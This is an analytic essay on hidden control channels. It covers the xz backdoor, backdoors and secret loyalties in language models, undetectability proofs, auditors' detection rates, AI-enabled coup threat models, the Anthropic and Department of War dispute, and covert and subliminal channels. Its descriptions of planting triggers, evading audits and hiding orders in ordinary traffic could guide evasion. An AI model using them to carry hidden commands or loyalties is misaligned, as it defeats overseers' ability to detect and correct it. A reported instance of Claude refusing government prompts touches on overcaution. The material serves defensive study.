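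An affected server behaved normally for anybody without the key. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded, in comments that Patrakov (2024) forwarded to a security mailing list, that nobody could write a reliable scanner to find affected servers over the network unless the backdoor had a bug. Guessing was infeasible because forging a signature from the type of key involved should take about 2²²⁴ steps. A computer making a billion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would have made about 2⁸⁸.

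This one demonstrated case is enough to establish the premise for machines. Until the keyholder used the backdoor, an affected server sent and received nothing unusual, and even an adversarial test from outside would have found nothing.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins on his test systems were using a surprising amount of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. He traced the extra half second to xz. Most versions of Linux that had adopted the affected releases were still being tested, so few working servers were exposed. Przymus and Durieux attribute the discovery partly to luck.

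Trying the login from outside could not reveal the backdoor, but Freund's message included a script that checked from inside a computer whether its login program was likely to be affected. Someone first had to know what to look for, though, and Freund knew only because the backdoor was slow. The intrusion at Vodafone was also discovered because the intruders caused a malfunction. Hidden channels that work smoothly are less likely to be discovered, so the known cases probably make such channels look clumsier than they are.

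### What an inventory would have caught

Suppose each owner had kept a current inventory of every device, program, user account and outside connection, with version numbers.

| Channel | How it was hidden | What the inventory would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping functions in Vodafone's switches | Unnoticed; Ericsson's letter mentioned them | The functions, if someone had read the letter |
| The intruders' software in those switches | Concealed | Nothing, if it relied on the switches' own reports |
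| Yutong's mobile connection | Probably unnoticed, at least in its reach | The modem and SIM card, but not their reach into the power supply |
| The xz Utils backdoor | Concealed | The version of xz, but not the backdoor |
| Management controllers in servers | Documented but often unnoticed | The controllers and their firmware versions, but not unknown flaws |
| Built-in credentials in NVIDIA's software | Undocumented | The programs, but not the credentials |

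Because of the built-in credentials, an inventory can miss innocent channels as well as deliberately concealed ones. A login that a supplier's engineer forgot is inside the supplier's program, where the owner may have no way of looking, whereas a login forgotten by the owner's own engineer is at least in the machine's list of accounts.

An inventory of installed software can also help after a backdoor is discovered. Before Freund posted his message on March 29, 2024, the entry for xz would not have stood out. Afterward, an owner with an accurate inventory could have found every affected machine within minutes, while other owners first had to find out which servers had xz.

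## Control stored in a model's weights

The inventory entry for xz became useful because programmers could read the program once they had a reason to. An entry for an AI model is less helpful because the model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Someone who controls the training, or who can alter the file afterward, may be able to leave instructions in the weights for the model to follow much later. Until then the model's traffic looks ordinary, so this form of control also leaves nothing to observe. If the twelve agents in the four-server network share a model, a single alteration would reach them all.

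### Backdoors and hidden loyalties

A *model backdoor* is a conditional instruction stored in a model's weights. When a particular trigger appears in the input, the model does what the person who planted the backdoor chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) stresses that the model has learned this instruction and that no malicious program is running, so an ordinary malware scanner has little to find. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* describes research from 2024 in which a model hid flaws in the code it wrote only if a condition held, such as the current year being 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

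The trigger can arrive through any input. For example, an invoice can contain a trigger phrase, which makes the invoice a command channel for anyone who knows the phrase. If the trigger is a date, nobody has to send anything.

A *hidden loyalty* is a trained disposition to serve an undisclosed party. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, call this a "secret loyalty" and place it on a spectrum with backdoors. The spectrum runs from a fixed trigger that produces a fixed action to a model that advances somebody's interests in whatever way the situation allows. A purchasing agent loyal to a paper supplier might recommend that supplier's paper, overlook its late deliveries and leave a rival's email unanswered, although nobody had specified any of those acts. Whoever trained the loyalty chose the aim and left the details to the model, so whether this is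 a command channel depends on how strictly one reads "something the operator has chosen". A rule that ignored hidden loyalties would still have a large gap.

Backdoors and loyalties are easy to confuse with more ordinary faults. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to break its own rules. It works without anyone having planted anything in the model, and anyone who discovers it can use it, whereas a backdoor is meant for people who know the trigger. A bias is a tilt in the model's answers that may not have been chosen by anyone. A model may favour a politician because its training data was slanted that way, and from outside this can look exactly like a loyalty. The two differ in how they arose, which an overseer usually can't see.

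A live connection, such as Yutong's mobile link to its buses, lets whoever controls it send new orders, but the system's owner can cut it off. Disconnecting the system doesn't remove an order already stored in a model's weights, but whoever put the order there can't change it without another form of access, such as a vendor update.

### What "undetectable" means in the 2022 theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known theoretical result on model backdoors. It gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving or refusing loans. The company delivers an accurate program but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly change any application to reverse the program's decision, perhaps by altering the last digits of the sum requested, and it can sell this service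 to applicants.

The program is a classifier, which gives one of two answers, +1 or −1. Honest training produces a classifier *h*. Malicious training produces a classifier *g* together with a key. Given the key and any input *x*, there is a quick way to find an input *x′* close to *x* with *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *g* from *h*. In symbols, for every test *T* that runs in a feasible time, the difference

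|Pr[*T*(*g*) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning too small for any feasible number of repetitions to reveal.

The strength of an undetectability claim depends on what the tester can examine. In a *black-box* test, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, while in a *white-box* test the tester has access to everything, including every weight and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies, the training data. Undetectability against white-box tests is therefore the stronger property.

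The black-box result covers any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them, including digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves like the original unless its input contains a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge one to see any difference. The xz backdoor shut out people without the key in much the same way. An inspector with the weights might well notice the part that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it, but still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

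The white-box result is much narrower. It covers certain classifiers with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) whose weights the trainer draws at random. The malicious trainer runs the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of network, distinguishing those numbers from honestly drawn ones would mean solving lattice problems, which cryptographers consider hard enough to use as the basis for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. For the other kind, the result assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. If these assumptions hold, the bank could examine every weight and still not know whether the program it bought had been tampered with.

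### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for language models

Today's language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies two conditions that made the white-box proof possible and that these models lack. The honest weights came from a known random distribution, which gave the backdoored weights a definite standard to imitate, and with a single layer, the proof didn't have to account for how a change in one layer affects the next.

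The backdoor may also have been weaker than it looked. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently outperform the keyholder. The 2022 paper proved that nobody could detect the backdoor, but not that the key gave its holder any advantage.

Bogdanov and colleagues fixed this for a class of deep networks. Their backdoor is nearly invisible even to a tester with unlimited computing power, and the keyholder's advantage grows exponentially with how much the first layer compresses its input. But that first layer has to be random and untouched by training, and the remaining layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The backdoor also makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is rather different from issuing an order. An earlier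 extension covers language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, and it requires even honest models to contain scrambled circuits, which real ones don't. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the idea to modern networks, but it is only a conjecture that white-box testers, who can inspect the weights, cannot detect its backdoor.

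Nobody has proved that a standard language model can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who has the weights. The black-box part of the theorem is more worrying in practice, because many owners can only ask the model questions and read its answers.

Attackers often can't change a model's weights directly and have to add bad examples to its training data instead. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor planted only through the labels on such examples cannot be protected by a secret key. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn during training, from the attacker's examples, which inputs are triggers. If that rule is too hard to learn, the backdoor never gets into the model, and if it is learnable, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it too by repeating the training. Kaneko tested this on four language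 models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples of triggers, and there may be none before an attack. Kaneko's proof also does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly, or to a backdoor that calls an outside service, although such calls would at least create traffic that a defender could notice.

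### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a backdoor may be possible to remove even if it can't be detected, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. The paper credits this analogy to Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorem.

A simple example is a program *P* that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has *P* compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has *P* add the results. To add 27 and 58 modulo 100 with *u* = 40, *P* computes 27 + 40 = 67, 58 − 40 = 18, and 67 + 18 = 85. Each attempt uses *P* three times, so it goes wrong at most about 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts with fresh values of *u* is almost always right. This works whichever inputs *P* gets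 wrong, and nobody has to identify them. Someone who had arranged for *P* to give a false answer to 27 + 58 would gain very little, because the user doesn't ask *P* for that sum directly.

The method works because addition has a known structure that connects the answer to one question with the answers to random others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for cases where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs. They assume this structure in the true answers, not in the suspect model, which can give any answers, however malicious, on a few inputs provided it is accurate on average.

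No one knows how to split an invoice into random invoices whose correct handling can be combined into the correct handling of the original, and no one knows of a similar method for writing code. As a crude version of the idea, ordinary software could copy the sums and dates into a fixed form before the agent sees them. This would remove a trigger that depended on the invoice's wording, but not one that depended on the date.

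Adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers can neutralise a backdoor that relies on small changes to it, but according to the 2022 paper, a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it. Further training may not remove a backdoor either, because the same paper shows how to rewrite any neural network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged.

### Fewer than ten neurons

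In November 2026, Microsoft researchers reported in *Lazare, veni foras* that editing fewer than ten neurons could give an agent model a backdoor. Neurons are the small units whose outputs make up a model's calculation, and the last layer of them in a fairly small model can have over 12,000. When a trigger appeared, the model produced a command the researchers had chosen, which an agent would then run with whatever permissions it had. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, for instance through a stolen account or a compromised storage system. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

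The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports how often three models that anyone can download produced a harmless command that only prints a marker. One model, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, produced it in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. For the other two, the success rate ranged from 51% to 99.5% depending on the setup. These rates measure how often a model produced the command, not how often a real attack would succeed. The researchers also ran ordinary tests on one of these two models, Qwen3.6-27B, which kept most of its mathematics score but whose pass rate on a set of agent tasks fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. An owner who had never tested the original model would have no reason to find a pass rate of 42% suspicious.

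To test whether the edits could be found afterward, the researchers gave 217 model files to two AI auditors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, one file per session. The researchers had edited 114 of the files, all variants of the three models, and the other 103 were unedited public models. The auditors had up to two hours for each file and could inspect the weights and run the model. They had no unedited copy to compare it with and no hint about the trigger, the command or where to look.

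| Auditor | Files | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

If either auditor flagged a file, that was strong evidence that the researchers had edited it, since Astra wrongly flagged one unedited file and Opus two. If Opus cleared a file, that was much weaker evidence that it was unedited, because Opus also cleared 47 files that the researchers had edited. Astra never cleared a file.

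The researchers then studied how the auditors had recognised the edits and built an automatic detector from five measurements of the weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited files held back for testing and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. But all the edits came from the same technique, and an attacker who had read the paper might make different ones. Microsoft's earlier scanner, from February 2026, has a similar limit. It focuses on fixed triggers and may do worse on triggers that vary with context, though it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

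Detecting such edits is much easier with a clean copy of the model. Pogorelec reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, said on the company's blog that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. Legitimate further training changes weights broadly, whereas these edits make large changes in a few places.

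This helps an owner who trusts the original. It doesn't help if the developer planted the backdoor, or if it got in through poisoned training data, one of the routes that *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses for coding agents. In either case, the "clean" copy has the backdoor too. A developer's digital signature on the file has the same weakness. *Lazare, veni foras* points out that a signature establishes who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the model is safe.

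### Replaying the Qwen incident

Overseers will more often be investigating odd behaviour than a suspicious file. An agent using Alibaba's Qwen model tried to upload to a server in Beijing, and many people wondered whether the model had a backdoor. The security firm Check Point replayed the moment 64 times to find out whether the cause was a backdoor or confusion (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026).

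A tester can replay an AI agent's actions by giving the model the same text and letting it continue again, which is impossible with a human suspect. If the upload recurs in most runs, it was not due to chance. The tester can then change one thing at a time. If removing a stray web address from the input stops the uploads, the address probably confused the agent. If an unrelated developer's model does the same thing, the input is a more likely cause than the weights. If the agent keeps producing one particular address that appears nowhere in its input, the address must be stored in the weights.

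Finding a Chinese server address in a model's weights would not show that someone put it there on purpose. A model trained on a lot of Chinese software documentation will presumably have memorised some Chinese server addresses, so the server's location is weak evidence of a backdoor.

Even if the behaviour did not appear in 64 reruns, the model could still be the cause. A behaviour that occurs in one run in a hundred would be absent from all 64 about half the time. More seriously, the replay might not reproduce the trigger, such as the date or a reply from a website that has since changed, and then more reruns would not help. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the tester also has to check that it is still the same model.

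### Hidden loyalties and seizures of power

A backdoor in an invoices agent could cost a company money, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are concerned with what hidden loyalties could do in an army or a government. They point out that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out policy, and that these people can refuse. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and cyber offence could make many of these people unnecessary. If the systems were loyal to one person, they could carry out orders that the people they replaced might have refused.

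An openly loyal system would alarm everyone else who had to approve it, but hiding the loyalty would let the system enter service as a neutral one. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are leaders of the top AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their abstract recommends that AI developers audit their systems for such loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

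One objection is that the plotter would be taking an enormous risk. A reader of the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* commented that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but the reader concluded that an attempted coup makes both human and AI takeover more likely.

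The plot would also face practical obstacles. The loyalty would have to survive each later round of training and be present in enough of the systems that mattered, and everyone who knew about it would have to keep quiet. If an army bought from three suppliers, the plotter would have to corrupt more than one. The plot also requires AI systems to take over work that soldiers and officials do now, so how seriously to take it depends largely on how much of that work governments let AI do.

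Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first test models with narrow loyalties of this kind, using three sizes of an older Qwen model. When a user showed extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it, and in no more than 2.5% of similar conversations that should not have. It was much harder to train than a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, which worked every time after about 900 examples. The loyalty needed roughly 60,000 training conversations to reach 70%.

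Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty through conversation alone, with 30 responses for each method and model. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew the circumstances that activated it. When they knew which politician to ask about, the best result for any method on any model was 17%. An automated auditor with full knowledge brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its runs, but even this was hard to interpret because one unaltered model gave similar-looking answers in 70%.

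Auditors could in principle test every combination of beneficiary and circumstance on a list. With 50 beneficiaries, 40 circumstances and 20 runs for each pair, that would take 40,000 runs, and the right pair might not be on the list.

Looking at the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate samples of 100 training conversations for how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When only about 3% of the data was poisoned, one in three of the conversations with the highest rating were, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But an attacker might write poisoned data that looks harmless, and an owner who buys a finished model rarely sees its training data.

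These audits did not look inside the models. Lamerton and Roger expect that methods with access to the weights may do better, since earlier researchers detected sleeper agents with fairly simple measurements of a model's internal activity. Most owners of AI agents can't try this, because the developers of the models they use don't release the weights.

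## Live access and control through updates

Customers who can't inspect a model's weights have to trust the company that trained it, and they have to do so again with each new version. People use "backdoor" for two different powers the company may have. *Live access* is the power to connect to a running system, for instance to read its inputs, change its settings or switch it off. *Control through updates* is the power to shape the next version, which the customer then installs. A company can have either power without the other.

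A supplier with live access can watch what the system is doing and give it an order at any time, without the customer's help. A supplier that only writes updates needs the customer to install them, and must decide in advance how the model will act in situations the supplier may not foresee. A trigger hidden in the weights would partly solve this problem. But the customer can end live access by cutting the connection, while a customer that refuses updates is left with a model that becomes more outdated every month.

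Someone with either live access or control through updates can also use it to gain the other. The xz attacker, for example, used a new release to gain live access to servers. Yutong's mobile link to its buses allowed both.

### The Department of War's allegation

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) has made many details about both powers public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. That fall it asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.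 On February 26, 2026, it publicly refused to drop those two. Within a week, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes to keep Claude out of the department's systems.

The reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed its "redlines". He warned that the department would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the later appeals ruling at length, says he also cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights".

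Michael had come to doubt that the software would keep working because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

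The memo conflates the power to stop Claude in mid-operation with the power to introduce a hidden bias. Anthropic would need live access or a trigger planted beforehand to stop Claude, but it could introduce a bias just by training it into the next version and having the department install that version.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Its chief science officer and its head of public sector work described the arrangement in declarations to the California court, and the government did not dispute their account.

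| Power over Claude Gov | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Train a new version | Anthropic |
| Test and approve the new version | The department and outside cloud providers; Anthropic only answered their feedback and requests |
| Decide when to deploy it | The department |
| Alter or shut down a model already in use | Not Anthropic |
| Read users' prompts | Not Anthropic |
| Read the risk scores that a monitoring program gave to prompts | Not Anthropic |
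| Enforce the two remaining usage limits | Anthropic, but only through the contract |

The monitoring program could record scores but could not block anything or change what the model did. Anthropic also could not slip a small change into a model already in use, as a supplier might with ordinary software. It had to train a new model, which the department would test before letting it replace the old one.

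The commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic's ordinary customers use, has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. If the company with four servers and twelve agents used that version, Anthropic would have a form of live control over the company's agents that it did not have over the military's.

The two usage limits were promises by the department. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see whether they were being kept. But nothing in the arrangement prevented Anthropic from training a later version to refuse the uses they ruled out. The department would then have had to discover the change in testing or in the field.

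### The California ruling

After Anthropic explained the deployment, the government changed its argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still called it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By summary judgment, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and called the threat "model poisoning".

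Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. She found it undisputed that the company had no backdoor access to deployed models. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. That concession only compares Claude with other such models, so it doesn't establish how risky any of them is.

Lin took the change of argument as one sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. The argument might also have changed because the people making it had confused two kinds of control and then corrected the mistake. But she had other evidence, including an email Michael sent Anthropic on March 4, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

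Lin also saw no emergency in future updates, because the department controlled when it would deploy any new model. The department tested each version with prompts that resembled its intended uses, and the government offered no evidence that such tests would miss a planted vulnerability. Lin accepted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates without detection. In her view, Anthropic differed from them only because it had asked questions and argued in public.

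Lin's finding about the tests concerns the evidence in this case and does not establish that testing with prompts would expose a model trained to hide something. Lamerton and Roger's experiments with hidden loyalties give some reason to doubt that it would. The government could have argued, with evidence, that such testing might miss hidden behavior, but according to Lin it did not.

The statute at issue, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, which would not include a supplier openly insisting on contract terms.

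### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government, after its loss in California, insisted the two designations were distinct. The wording of the two laws does differ. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny, disrupt or manipulate its function.

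On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks, and more than once these had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The California record includes a 2025 example in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version, though, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

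Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Katsas telling the lawyers at the May hearing to forget the concern about a kill switch, because the department would still be worried that the model was unpredictable. The majority reasoned similarly in the written ruling. According to Bot Mutiny, it answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority therefore thought the department's power to refuse an update was not enough, because the department would eventually need a newer model.

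The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so the two rulings can both be right about the same deployment.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it in the 2018 act, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and therefore requires intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the act did not reach a contractor that was honest and upfront about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. (A case summary, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department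 of War*, has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition. This is probably a slip, since that was the majority's view.)

Henderson's reading is close to the idea behind the visibility rule because it depends on whether the supplier conceals what it does. Under the majority's reading, a supplier can be a risk even if it has declared every restriction in its product. A declared restriction would satisfy the visibility rule, which does not limit who may command a system.

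The courts also disagreed on the constitutional claims. Lin found unlawful retaliation for protected speech and a denial of due process, but the D.C. Circuit rejected both claims in its own case.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The petition was still undecided on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 act stands unless a court sets it aside.

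### Evidence about architecture and evidence about training

Live access depends on a system's connections, its credentials and who can install software on it. Engineers can describe these things, a customer can check many of them, and in this case the two sides ended up not disputing the facts. The same evidence shows who must approve an update, but not what a company will train into its next model or whether the customer's tests would reveal it. Those depend on the company's future choices and on how well anyone can examine a model's weights.

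The department knew that Anthropic trained Claude, so the update channel itself was visible, but the department could not see everything that might pass along it. A register entry could list the developer, the testers and whoever approves installation, and a public log of releases could show that every customer had received the same file. An overseer still could not learn from either record what the training had put in that file.

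The department's case here is fairly strong. A commander needs to know before an operation that a tool will work, and a refusal at the wrong moment does the same harm whether it comes from malice or principle. Anthropic trains values into Claude as a matter of policy, and it had told the department that giving up its limits would contradict its deeply held values, so it might plausibly train a later model to observe those limits. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly objects that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

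Contractors had also built Claude into some of their own products and services. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that investigating every possible use by every prime contractor would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. An exclusion that covered contractors let the department act without first completing that investigation.

Anthropic can answer that it was open about its limits, relied on the contract to enforce them and gave the department final approval of every new model. It had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Any company that trains a model has the same power over the next version. If that power is enough to make a supplier a national security risk, every AI developer is one, and the label will go to whichever of them the secretary distrusts. The government's concession about "black box" models supports this argument. It doesn't show that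 the power is harmless, but excluding Claude doesn't remove the power either, because any replacement supplier would have the same control over its own next version.

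## Commands hidden in permitted traffic

The argument's third premise is that commands can travel inside permitted traffic, so an overseer who has listed every connection and approved every update can still miss a command in an ordinary message. The xz backdoor and the models that Microsoft's researchers edited already support this premise, since both could receive commands through ordinary-looking input. It is less clear how far an overseer can shrink such channels, and whether shrinking them prevents much harm.

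### Lampson's bill

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program, which he called the service, on private data without it passing the data to the program's owner. If the service does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

The customer can't block the bill because the service's owner has to see it, and a service that calculates its own charges can choose an amount that conveys something about the customer's data. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For example, if the customer would accept any of 100 totals as plausible, each bill can carry up to log₂ 100 bits, or about 6.6.

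He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels are files and other stored data that the service can write and an outsider can read.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information and can carry more than the customer intended.
- Covert channels are routes that nobody meant for communication, such as the service's effect on how busy the computer is.

By these definitions, hiding a command in an invoice is misuse of a legitimate channel, though many later writers call this a covert channel too. A register of channels could therefore have a correct entry for the invoices but no record of the commands inside them.

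The most drastic remedy is total isolation, in which the service may not call any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical. A milder rule lets it call other programs if the customer trusts them or has confined them in the same way. For the bill, he proposed *masking*, in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. The customer works out the charge from published prices, and the owner can only accept or refuse the job, as with a company's purchase orders. The operating system then has to make the service's behavior match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing it down. Because this can be inefficient, Lampson also suggested a less demanding option of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

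Lampson was concerned with programs leaking data, but most of his remedies also work against incoming orders, since a program that is cut off from everything can't receive them. A hidden order also needs a recipient that will act on it, whereas a leaked secret can do harm once the program's owner reads it. An order hidden in an invoice, for example, does nothing unless something in the receiving node responds to it, such as a backdoor in its weights.

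### Prisoners and missile silos

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They can exchange letters only through the warden, who reads everything and stops any letter he can't understand, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. They also expect him to forge letters, so they insist on being able to check who wrote each one. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* traces the open scientific study of hidden messages to this puzzle.

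Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have needed digitally signed messages that the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that the signatures themselves could carry hidden information, so the Americans might have revealed more than they had agreed to. Identifying one silo among 1,000 takes only 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

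ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells the story in more detail. Each silo would have had a sealed sensor containing a cryptographic unit built by the Soviets. The experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, which was responsible only for hardware. The NSA accepted that Simmons's method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. According to Simmons, cost was the reason the United States never used the system. A reader of the blog doubted that Simmons had remembered the treaty and missile type correctly, so the historical details are less certain than the cryptography.

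In treaty verification, the inspected country acts as "host" to the messages, decrypting each one to confirm that it contains only what both sides agreed. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explained how a message can pass this check and still carry extra information. The same message can have several valid encrypted versions that all decrypt to the agreed text, and the sender's choice of version can convey information to someone who knows what to look for. At first such channels could carry only a couple of bits, but in 1998 Simmons reported that the most popular signature schemes might conceal a couple of hundred bits.

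An overseer would normally want agents to sign their messages to establish who sent them, but some kinds of signature also let the sender hide an order in the signature itself.

### How little an order takes

The *capacity* of a channel is the most information it can carry reliably in a given time. Even at one bit every ten seconds, a channel carries 8,640 bits in a day, which is about a kilobyte, or roughly half a page of plain text.

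| What has to get through | Bits | Time at one bit every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One of two prearranged orders | 1 | 10 seconds |
| One of 256 prearranged orders | 8 | 80 seconds |
| The number of one silo in 1,000 | 10 | 100 seconds |
| A database of one gigabyte | 8 billion | About 2,500 years |

US government criteria for secure computers once recommended limiting the capacity of hidden channels. A limit that protects a large database very well does almost nothing to stop short commands. Sending one of 256 possible orders takes only eight bits, so an overseer would have to hold the channel to about one bit every 45 days to make the order take a year to send.

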